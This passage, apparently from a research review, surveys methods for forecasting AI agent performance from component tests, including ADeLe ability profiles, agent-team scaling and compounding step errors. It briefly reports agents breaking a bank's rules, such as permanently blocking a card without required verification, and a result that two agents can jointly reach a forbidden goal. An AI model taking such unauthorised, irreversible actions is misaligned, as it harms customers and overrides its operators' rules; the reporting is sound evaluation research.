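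Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions. To find a model's ability on a scale, they took the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand on that scale. The model's ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%.

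Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability also stays the same when other models join the comparison, which isn't true of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

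The ADeLe Team gives another reason to choose the scales in advance. Statistical methods such as principal component analysis find only abilities on which the models differ, so they miss any ability that every model in a study has or that none has. PACE had this problem with its programming questions.

#### How well it predicts

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand levels and a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. They used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Their main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

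| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The calibration error is the gap between the predicted probability of success and the model's actual success rate. It matters more than the AUROC for forecasting an average score, and an error of 4 points on entirely new benchmarks is impressive. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. Its AUROC matched ADeLe's on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and its calibration was several times worse. It also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the ADeLe predictor took four seconds on an ordinary processor after GPT-4o had rated the questions.

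Microsoft's *ADeLe* announcement gives a higher figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That looks like the AUROC on new questions from familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

The predictions don't seem to depend on the whole profile. With six of the 19 ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74, almost the same as with all 19. The full list may still help to explain failures.

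#### Which rule fits

A random forest doesn't show how the abilities combine, so Zhou and colleagues also tried simple formulas. They illustrate the method with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2.

To turn this into a probability, the formulas subtract each demand from the matching ability and put the result through the S-shaped curve σ. The four values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The forecast now depends heavily on the rule:

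| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 0.07 |
| Take the smallest | 0.12 |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) | 0.52 |
| Ordinary average | 0.67 |

The question looks easy under an ordinary average, which lets strengths fully make up for weaknesses, and nearly hopeless under multiplication or the minimum, which don't. On the real data, a compromise between the geometric mean and the ordinary average worked best, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74 for either of them. Multiplication would also score 0.74, because it ranks the questions in the same order as the geometric mean and AUROC depends only on the order. Strengths therefore seem to partly make up for weaknesses, but the differences in AUROC are small. The comparison is also imperfect because the formulas include the chance of guessing the answer as one more value. For an open-ended question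 that chance is close to zero, which makes the product low however able the model is.

Every simple formula did much worse than the random forest, with calibration errors of 10 points or more on average. Plain multiplication also gives forecasts that are too low when there are many parts. If a model's ability is two levels above the demand on all 18 scales, each value is 0.88, and the product is only 0.10. The forecast would be that the model will probably fail, even though it easily exceeds every demand, only because the task was divided into 18 parts instead of three.

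#### Explanations, and agents

ADeLe's explanations can also be wrong. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes a hypothetical model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. Given a question that demands 4 in formal sciences and 3 in natural sciences, the model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science. But because the question's demand is higher in formal sciences, the failure counts against the model's ability there and is left out of the calculation for natural sciences. Profiles are less reliable for models with more uneven abilities, which are the models for which they should be most useful.

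ADeLe has not yet been shown to predict how agents perform. The models tested answered text questions without tools, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the benchmarks involved interaction or changing plans along the way. The scales describe cognitive demands on a model, and none of them covers the scaffold or the tools. The ADeLe Team has invited other researchers to help develop newer versions because models and agents have become much stronger since the first. The results so far are good evidence that ability profiles can predict single answers on unfamiliar tests. However, the method's score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks, which suggests that the drop could be considerably larger in moving from single answers to agents.

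### A fitted rule for teams of agents

Another approach is to build many combined systems and fit the rule to their results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for teams of agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six agent benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, office work, planning in the game Minecraft, bug fixing and command-line tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

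- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together
- agents under a coordinator
- agents that debated with one another
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct discussion.

One older model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. A team and a single agent got the same total computing budget, so each team member had less than a single agent did.

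The fitted rule is a weighted sum. Its simplest version has three predictors: an index of the model's ability based mostly on ordinary tests, the number of tools, and the number of agents. The full version adds 16 terms, which cover a single agent's score on the same benchmark, how much the agents communicate, and how these factors interact. Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted the rule to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. Both versions explained a little over a third of the variation, with an R² of 0.36 for the simple version and 0.37 for the full one, so the additional terms contributed almost nothing.

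Replacing the ability index with each model's average score as a single agent improved the result to 0.41. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.45, so the general index was a poor guide to agent ability, at least among these nine models.

#### When extra agents hurt

Extra agents helped most on financial analysis, where a coordinator and its team scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could read the company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, between 17% and 35% compared with 57%. Crafting an item may take just three steps, each dependent on the one before. The teams divided these steps among their members anyway and used much of their budget on messages.

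The fitted rule implies that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. Bug fixing fits this pattern, since single agents averaged 52% on SWE-bench Verified and the teams between 44% and 51%. But debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent already scored 63%, and a coordinator lowered the score on command-line tasks from 34% to 28%. The term that produces the threshold was also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for similarity among results from the same benchmark, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

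The results for independent agents show how the "any one is enough" formula can fail. A single agent succeeded 47% of the time on average. By the formula, three independent attempts at that rate, with a perfect checker, would succeed 85% of the time. The independent teams succeeded 37% of the time. The formula's assumptions didn't hold, because the team members had smaller budgets and nothing in the system compared their answers or picked out the right one.

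#### How far the rule carries

Kim and colleagues report that the rule picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for guessing. That is useful to a developer working on one of the same six benchmarks. The rule did less well when they tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but that team was best for none. The predicted scores were off by 7.7 points on average. Guessing 45%, roughly the average in the original experiments, for all 15 results would have been off by only about five points.

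All three newer models had an ability index of 75, and the rule predicted that each would score 52% as a single agent. They scored 45%, 36% and 34%. Kim and colleagues also found it hard to predict actual scores on a benchmark they had left out of the fit.

Even where the rule works, it depends on more than component tests, because one of its main predictors is the single agent's score on the same benchmark, which comes from an end-to-end test. The rule mostly helps someone with a working agent decide whether to add more agents.

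### Who chooses the parts?

The main objection to this approach is that its forecasts depend on someone first choosing the right parts and the right rule for combining them. The examples so far give this objection a lot of support. Splitting a task into more parts can change the forecast from likely success to likely failure, and so can replacing a product with an average. Many tasks also have no single correct list of parts. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question about the distance between two little-known villages. One model might have to extract angles and distances from several documents and do some difficult geometry, while another might have learned the answer in training.

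Defenders of the approach reply that they can estimate both the parts and the rule from data. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers test how well the scales predict real results and keep the useful ones. On this view, the list of parts is a hypothesis, and researchers can identify a bad list by its bad forecasts.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the scaffold. In simplified form,

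chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty).

A computer estimates all three from records of which agents solved which tasks. If model A has run in scaffolds X and Y, and model B only in X, the formula can forecast how B will do in Y. This works only if a scaffold adds the same amount to every model, and Gorinova and colleagues cite results that suggest it often doesn't.

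If a system's ability is even roughly the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's, far less testing is needed. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 216 models and 90 scaffolds, which could form 19,440 pairs. The data cover 497 agent configurations, under 3% of that number. By adding the two abilities, a forecaster needs only 306 numbers, one for each model and scaffold, to cover every pair.

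Task difficulty can also be estimated from data. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* calculates it for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, then trains a predictor to estimate it from a description of the task, its environment and the available actions, before any agent has tried the task. The data average only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, which is too few to show much about whether repeated attempts fail together, a question that matters for the retry formulas. *Agent psychometrics* finds that difficulty estimates for coding tasks improve with information about the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. Benchmark designers can use all of this information, but a company that wants to know whether an agent can solve a new problem doesn't have the solution yet.

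The reply therefore answers much of the objection, but the approach loses some of its appeal. *Agent psychometrics* estimates "model ability" from whole coding tasks, so the score no longer measures a separate skill, and it doesn't show whether a weak model is bad at planning or at writing code. The estimates also cover only parts already used in a working agent. A developer who invents a new kind of memory can't use the formula until an agent with that memory has run some tasks.

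## The view that only the assembled system can be tested

Some researchers think testers can't predict from an agent's parts how it will perform, whether or not those parts are new. They think testers have to build the system and give it whole tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) takes this position and treats task completion in the actual environment as the main measure.

The argument has four steps:

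1. A component test puts the model in a situation that the tester chose.
2. A working agent is often in a situation that its own earlier actions helped to create.
3. A model can be good at a skill in chosen situations and bad at it in situations of its own making.
4. So the only way to find out how well the agent performs is to run the whole system.

In the SymPy job, a component test might give the model `kernS` and the crash report and ask for a corrected version. The agent needs the same skill but has to use it in worse conditions, because it must first find the function itself. By then it may have opened a similar function in the wrong file, left a half-finished edit in the right one, and filled its prompt with output from failed commands.

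Few people would deny that agents' own actions create many of the situations they face. People disagree about how much this hurts the agents' performance, and whether a forecaster could account for the effect without running the system.

### How an agent's actions affect its later steps

Much of the evidence comes from agents that operate a phone. The easy way to test them uses recordings of a person doing a task. The test shows the model each screen in turn, along with the person's earlier actions, and the model has to choose the next action. Even if it chooses wrongly, the test moves on to the next recorded screen.

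*UI-S1* (2025) reports scores on such a test alongside success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks performed on a simulated phone. The agent AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose correctly at 69% of the recorded steps but completed only 16% of the AndroidWorld tasks. The paper's own agent, UI-S1-7B, chose correctly at 68% of the steps and completed 34% of the tasks. The two tests use different tasks, so the drop from 69% to 16% isn't very informative by itself. But someone with only the step scores would have expected the two agents to do about equally well on AndroidWorld.

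Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, worked out when step scores are a reliable guide. Their theorem gives a minimum for the agent's success rate:

success rate ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × *e*.

*H* is the maximum number of steps, and *e* is the share of test steps at which the agent chooses an invalid action. (An action can differ from the recorded one and still be valid.) *C* is the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some point in the agent's own runs than in the test. In a ten-step task with an error rate of 2%, an agent that always meets the same mix of situations as in the test has a *C* of 1 and succeeds at least 80% of the time. If *C* is 3, the minimum falls to 40%, and if *C* is 5, it falls to zero. If the agent can get into a situation that the test never included, the theorem doesn't apply, and even an excellent step score doesn't guarantee any rate of success.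 Real agents can do better than the minimum because they can recover from invalid actions, which the theorem treats as fatal.

Yang and colleagues also compared step scores with AndroidWorld success for versions of their models saved during training. The correlation was 0.89 when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point and 0.63 without it. We would expect this difference from the theorem, since a model that moves further from the recorded behaviour is more likely to end up in situations the test doesn't cover.

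Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that matched words with numbers, then supplied one word at a time and asked for a running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Wrong earlier answers affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but had little effect on models that reason before they answer.

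That result limits the argument, because the strongest agents now use reasoning models. But while a model can ignore a wrong total in its history and add up the numbers again, ignoring the deletion of a file does not bring the file back. Agents can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with a crowded prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the context window filling up.

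An agent's freedom to act can also help it. *UItron* (2025) reports that a phone agent did consistently better in live apps than in tests based on recordings, probably because it could explore and correct its mistakes. In the recorded tests, one wrong step failed the whole task. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected an action, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when they had forgotten a detail or skipped a step and got no error message.

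### Robot skills, alone and in sequence

Robots allow a cleaner comparison, because a tester can keep the skill and the scene the same and change only the starting position. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in simulated homes. The robot has trained skills, such as moving to an object or picking it up. An agent calls one skill at a time, and a separate model looks at the camera images to decide whether it worked. For the isolated tests, Rui and colleagues placed the robot where a human-controlled robot had been just before using the skill. In the full tasks, each skill started from the state in which the previous one had ended.

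The robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%) when it performed each of seven skills in isolation. It picked up objects in 28 of 29 attempts, opened doors in 7 of 7, put objects on surfaces in 6 of 6 and moved to a target in 27 of 35. When it used the skills in sequence, during one run of each of ten household tasks, it succeeded in 100 of 232 attempts (43%) and finished one task, turning on a radio. Over three runs of each task, it completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan.

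Long tasks would be hard even if starting positions made no difference. If the robot had an 87% chance of success at every step and could not retry, multiplying those chances gives an estimate that it would complete about 45% of the average plan and finish about two of the ten tasks. The real robot finished one task, which is not far below this estimate. But it completed only 19.5% of the average plan, well below 45%, even though it was allowed to retry.

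A typical problem was that the robot stopped where it could see an object but not reach it, so the movement looked successful but the robot couldn't pick the object up. The robot finished none of the ten tasks when the movement check required only that it reach the right area. It completed the radio task after Rui and colleagues changed the check to require the target to be within arm's reach.

The drop from 87% to 43% probably exaggerates the effect. A stuck robot tries the same hard step several times, and each failure counts. The check on movement may also have been stricter in the full tasks than in the isolated tests, and some skills had only six or seven isolated trials. Still, the same trained skills failed far more often when the robot had to start from positions it had got itself into.

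### Is the loss predictable?

Even if skills carry over badly, someone has to run every system only if the loss varies between models in ways that component scores don't reveal. If all models lost about the same share of their ability when they became agents, component scores would still rank the agents correctly, and a forecaster could adjust for the usual loss. Song and colleagues usually picked the better of two agents using questions that involve no environment.

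*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even though neither could reach it alone, if some step requires a capability from each. Tests of separate components therefore can't guarantee that a combined system is safe. But a forecast can be useful without being a guarantee, so experiments are needed to measure how much the loss in predictive accuracy varies.

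Guo and colleagues designed their banking study to address this view. They scored 15 models from eight families on seven component skills: understanding a task over several turns, finding relevant information, using knowledge, combining material from long documents, reasoning, following constraints on output, and judging whether their own answers were correct.

They then examined 1,451 trajectories, or complete records of agent runs, with 96 or 97 for each model. An automated grader scored the seven operations in the agent's loop, such as planning and recovery, without seeing the model's name or the task's result. It gave 1 if the agent did what the operation required, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it failed. They used a regression to forecast each model's results from those of the other model families.

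| Information used to predict the task score | Average miss, in points | Rank correlation | Predictive skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | 8.5 | undefined | 0 |
| Component scores | 6.9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Operation scores | 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The component scores added very little to the operation scores. They predicted choosing actions (skill of 0.44) and planning (0.41) better than recovery (0.18) and deciding when to stop (0.15). This pattern would be expected if the argument is right, since recovery and deciding when to stop both depend on what the agent has already done.

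Guo and colleagues define the capability realization gap as the difference between an agent's observed operation score and the score predicted from its component scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap. Its predicted score of 68.5 was the highest of all 15 models, but its observed score of 54.8 was the second lowest. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 beat their predictions by 8.0, 6.3 and 5.5 points. On recovery alone, Fable 5 and Opus 5 each beat their predictions by about 20 points.

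### How much the banking study shows

The operation scores come from the same runs as the task scores, which makes the rise in skill from 0.38 to 0.73 less impressive. Someone who has read the record of a run and graded the agent's decisions should have a good idea of how it ended. The result suggests that the seven operations capture much of what separates good runs from bad ones, but it doesn't show that they can predict new runs.

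The forecasts from component scores are also sensitive to how the regression is tuned. One setting controls how strongly the regression shrinks its weights, and Guo and colleagues chose their main value for it after trying several on the same 15 models. In a stricter version they also report, which chooses the setting without using the model family being predicted, the forecasts missed the task score by an average of 7.8 points, hardly better than the 8.5 for guessing the average. They missed the overall operation score by an average of 8.0 points, worse than the 5.9 for guessing.

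One weak model accounts for much of the remaining predictive success. MiniMax M3 had by far the lowest score for task understanding and also the lowest operation score. Leaving it out of the accuracy calculation lowers the predictive skill for the overall operation score from 0.37 to about 0.13. Among the other models, component scores helped very little in predicting which would make good banking agents. This supports the view that testers have to run the system. But if the prediction is barely better than an average, the gap between a model's predicted and actual scores mostly reflects how far above or below average it performed.

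The gaps do seem to be stable within banking. Guo and colleagues divided the 93 tasks that all the models had attempted into groups of 37 and 56, keeping similar tasks together, and calculated the gaps for each group. The rank correlation between the two sets of overall gaps was 0.80, and the median across 20 other splits was 0.76. A tester could perhaps run a new model on a few dozen tasks, measure its gap, and use that gap to correct forecasts for the rest. This wouldn't work for recovery, where the correlation on the main split was 0.01. And since all the tasks were in banking, the study can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would also fall short of predictions in other work, such as fixing software.

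Guo and colleagues also tested whether single mistakes cause failures. They went back to the middle of a run, corrected or damaged one piece of content, such as a plan or a tool name, and let the agent continue. In 12 of the 17 sets of comparisons, the average task score didn't change. Correcting one tool name turned a failure into a success, but repeating the same repair didn't. So a low planning score doesn't show that a better plan would have made the run succeed. Those who want to test only the whole system might take this as support, since it suggests that a run depends on too many things for one local repair to matter much.

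Another of the experiments counts against this view. Three models took over from the same saved points in banking conversations, with the same history, records and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules at 6 of 18 points, GLM-5.2 at 3 and Claude Fable 5 at 1. In one case, Gemini permanently blocked a stolen card without the required verification in all three attempts. The models' own earlier actions can't explain the difference, because all three inherited the same history. A component test could therefore detect at least part of Gemini's weakness if it started from a realistic point in the middle of a task.

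### Tests between the two extremes

Self-driving car researchers have dealt with the same problem for years. In an open-loop test, a program plans a route through recorded traffic, and the tester compares the plan with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the program drives a simulated car and has to deal with the consequences. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives much the same explanation for why the results disagree: the program faces situations created by the human driver in open-loop tests and by its own driving in closed-loop tests.

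According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), older open-loop measures have almost no correlation with closed-loop results. But the paper's method, which adds a second stage with situations the car could plausibly have reached, correlates strongly with closed-loop results and needs far less simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work at Waymo in which open-loop errors predicted closed-loop failures among programs of the same design, but not across designs. If language-model agents behave similarly, a developer could use component scores to compare a new model with its predecessor, but a customer comparing models from several companies would need to run them as agents.

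*UI-S1* has a similar intermediate test for phone agents. It keeps the recorded screens but shows the model its own earlier actions and reasoning instead of the person's, and it stops at the first wrong action. Its scores had an R² of 0.93 with AndroidWorld success, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary step test. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, found a much smaller improvement with a related method, from 0.48 to 0.62, across only six models. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but testers may be able to approximate an end-to-end result without a full run.

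### End-to-end tests are samples too

Defenders of component tests can also fairly reply that an end-to-end test covers only some tasks, in one scaffold, with one budget, so anyone who applies its result elsewhere is making a forecast too. Four reported AndroidWorld scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, show how far such a forecast can miss, since the highest is nearly three times the lowest. Yang and colleagues report 7.8% for the model by itself and 15.7% with an added module that summarises each step. *UI-S1* lists 14.9% with one prompt and 22.0% in another setup.

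*AGIBenchmark* (2026) takes this view and tests the combination of model, agent loop and tools. This is accurate, but every new scaffold then creates a new system with no score. *Terminal Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the measured performance of command-line agents depends on the configuration and test conditions as well as the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) extends the point to safety, where good results in one deployment may not hold in another.

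Despite this reply, the two kinds of test are not equally good. In the banking study, gaps on 37 tasks predicted gaps on 56 others fairly well, while component scores predicted neither set of gaps well. Extrapolating from one set of banking tasks to another in the same scaffold is usually safer than extrapolating from a reasoning test to a banking agent. But a developer who wants to know about a different scaffold or a much longer task may have no end-to-end result from a similar system and task.

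An end-to-end failure can also hide a skill. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something it had set up earlier in the task, but most of the time it had failed before there was anything to reuse. A better scaffold might get the model past the early steps and reveal a skill that the original test never reached.

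## Do the success rates of single steps multiply?

An agent that fails early never reaches the later steps of its task, and a longer task gives it more chances to fail. The simplest way to put a number on this is to apply the multiplication rule from the bug-fixing example to every step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task needs all *n* steps, then

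chance of success = *p*^*n*.

If the success rates of single steps multiply, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 69 steps, its chance of success falls below one half. This is a null model, a simple prediction to test before looking for anything more complicated.

Under this formula, a small gain in step accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.5% accuracy, that length doubles to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% it reaches about 693. On a component test with 200 questions, the three agents would make about two errors, one error and usually none, so the test could hardly tell them apart. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while the tasks that models can complete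 grow much longer.

### Half-lives

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In the formula above it is the same at every step, 1 − *p*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If the hazard rate is constant, success decays like a radioactive material:

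chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which serves as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about one seventieth as long. For GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, those lengths are 44 minutes for 80% and two minutes for 99%.

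METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them 15 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% figure would be 19 minutes. Ord found that the exponential curve implied by a constant risk fitted the agents in METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

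People didn't fit so well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.)

Fitting a curve to whole-task results doesn't measure the success rate of any single step, though. A direct test has to measure each step's success rate separately, multiply the rates, and compare the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task.

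### A result far above the prediction

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *APIFlow-Bench*, using office-style jobs in simulated company software. In a typical job, a nightly download has failed because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and report the latest reading. The benchmark has 241 single jobs and 226 chains of up to 20 jobs in the same simulated system. Nineteen models attempted each single job and each chain five times, all in the same scaffold.

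GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs on average. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts success on about 35% of the 20-job chains, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because in two of the eleven simulated systems with full-length chains, no model ever passed the 20-job chain, and the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention. Without those two systems, GPT-5.5 passed 88.9%. Across all the models, the predicted rate for the remaining nine systems was 41%, and the actual rate was 74%.

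Much of the gap probably comes from the formula's exponent, which counts all 20 jobs in the chain. An agent on a 20-job chain receives one goal, centred on the last job. The grader checks only the final answer, the final state of the system, and any earlier results that something later depends on. Successful runs on the clean 20-job chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job, so the agents evidently skipped much of the nominal work. At 94.9% per job, the formula predicts a 72.7% success rate for a chain of about six jobs.

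A second reason, according to Wan and colleagues, may be that a model that handles the early jobs in a simulated system tends to handle the later ones too. The failures were not spread evenly. Of 219 failed runs on the clean 20-job chains, 169 left the simulated system in the correct final state and failed only because the agent misreported the answer, and 167 of those 169 came from two systems. The experiment can't show how much of the gap each reason explains.

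### Results below the prediction

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, conclude the opposite, that reliability falls faster than multiplication implies. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. They count a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on the long tasks, but the model reached 22%. For Mistral Nemo, counting a medium task as two short ones predicts 29% on the medium tasks, but the model reached 12%.

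The full results don't support that as a general rule. On long tasks, eight of the ten models score above the prediction from the same fourth-power calculation. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63%, against a prediction of 30%. The average score is 51%, against an average prediction of 46%. On medium tasks, six of the ten models score below the prediction, one of them by a fraction of a point.

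The factor of four is also a guess. Short tasks take a person up to five minutes and long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours, so measured in human time the factor is at least six. But some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. With partial credit, the average software score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A forecaster who doesn't know the number of steps can make multiplication look too optimistic or too pessimistic by choosing a different exponent.

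*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial tasks with an exact length. In one, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must inspect each link to find the next. Nine models, most of them well behind today's best, produced 10,664 runs on four kinds of task. Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and repeated multiplication fitted best in 28.

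But fitting better than a straight line or a sudden cliff is a low bar, and the hidden-chain results don't look like a constant chance per step:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

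The last column squares the success rate at eight links, and the three large models did much worse than that. The small one improved as the chain grew, which is inconsistent with every version of the formula. However, the percentages look like multiples of 1/15, so each may come from only about 15 runs. Across the long runs of all tasks, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. So Mittal's own step records contradict the constant rate that the fitted formula assumes.

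### Errors that make later steps harder

Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls they found to persistent errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Though plausible, this can't be the whole explanation, because a task that needs every step to succeed fails at the first error, and later errors make no difference.

For a given average step accuracy, more runs are free of mistakes when errors cluster in the same runs. Suppose there are 100 errors in total across 100 runs of ten steps. If the errors are scattered at random, about 35 runs will have none, but if they take up every step of ten runs, the other 90 will have none.

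A score below the prediction must therefore have another cause. The task may have more steps than the forecaster thought, or the steps may be harder in the long task than in the short test. An error that would not by itself make the task fail can still make later steps harder.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites an experiment on ChainSWE, a set of 100 chains of bug reports covering 304 bugs from 54 projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when they met each one in a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier edits. The bugs were the same, so a forecaster who multiplied 58.9% by itself for each bug in a chain would be using a step accuracy that no longer applies by the second or third bug.

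The paper recommends separating this loss from the drop expected when success rates multiply. If an agent succeeds at single repairs 80% of the time, four independent repairs should all succeed 41% of the time. A result of 41% therefore needs no special explanation, but a result of 10% would mean that the long task adds another difficulty, such as damage from earlier edits or the agent forgetting its goal.

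### Errors that agents repair

Multiplying the success rates of single steps assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Real agents sometimes notice that a command failed and try again, and even a modest ability to do this can greatly raise the predicted success rate.

Imagine an agent whose work is either in a good state or a bad one. At each step, good work has a 5% chance of going bad, and bad work has a 50% chance of being put right. In a long run, the two movements balance when

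share of time in a good state = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + error rate) = 0.50 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 91%.

The balance arrives within a few steps and then holds, however long the task. Without repair, the chance of 50 good steps in a row is 0.95^50, or 8%. The error rate is the same in every row here:

| Chance of repairing an error at each step | In a good state after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 1% | 20% |
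| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% |

This works only if the grader checks the final state and the errors can be reversed. An agent that pays the wrong supplier, for example, may not be able to get the money back in a later step.

The repair rate is harder to find than the error rate. Component scores hardly predicted recovery in the banking study, and research on failed runs provides only partial evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to the original error, which typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it.

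The sample contains only failed runs, so these numbers can make recovery look rarer than it is. The sample excludes any run in which the agent made a mistake at the start, noticed it and finished the job. To estimate a repair rate, a tester would also have to count errors in successful runs.

### Unequal tasks

An average step accuracy can also mislead because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 90%, which implies a 35% success rate on ten-step tasks (0.90^10). But the agent completes 90% of the easier tasks and 12% of the harder ones, so its actual success rate is 51%. The gap widens as tasks get longer. At 50 steps, the average implies a success rate of 0.5%, but the agent succeeds 30% of the time, almost entirely on the easier tasks.

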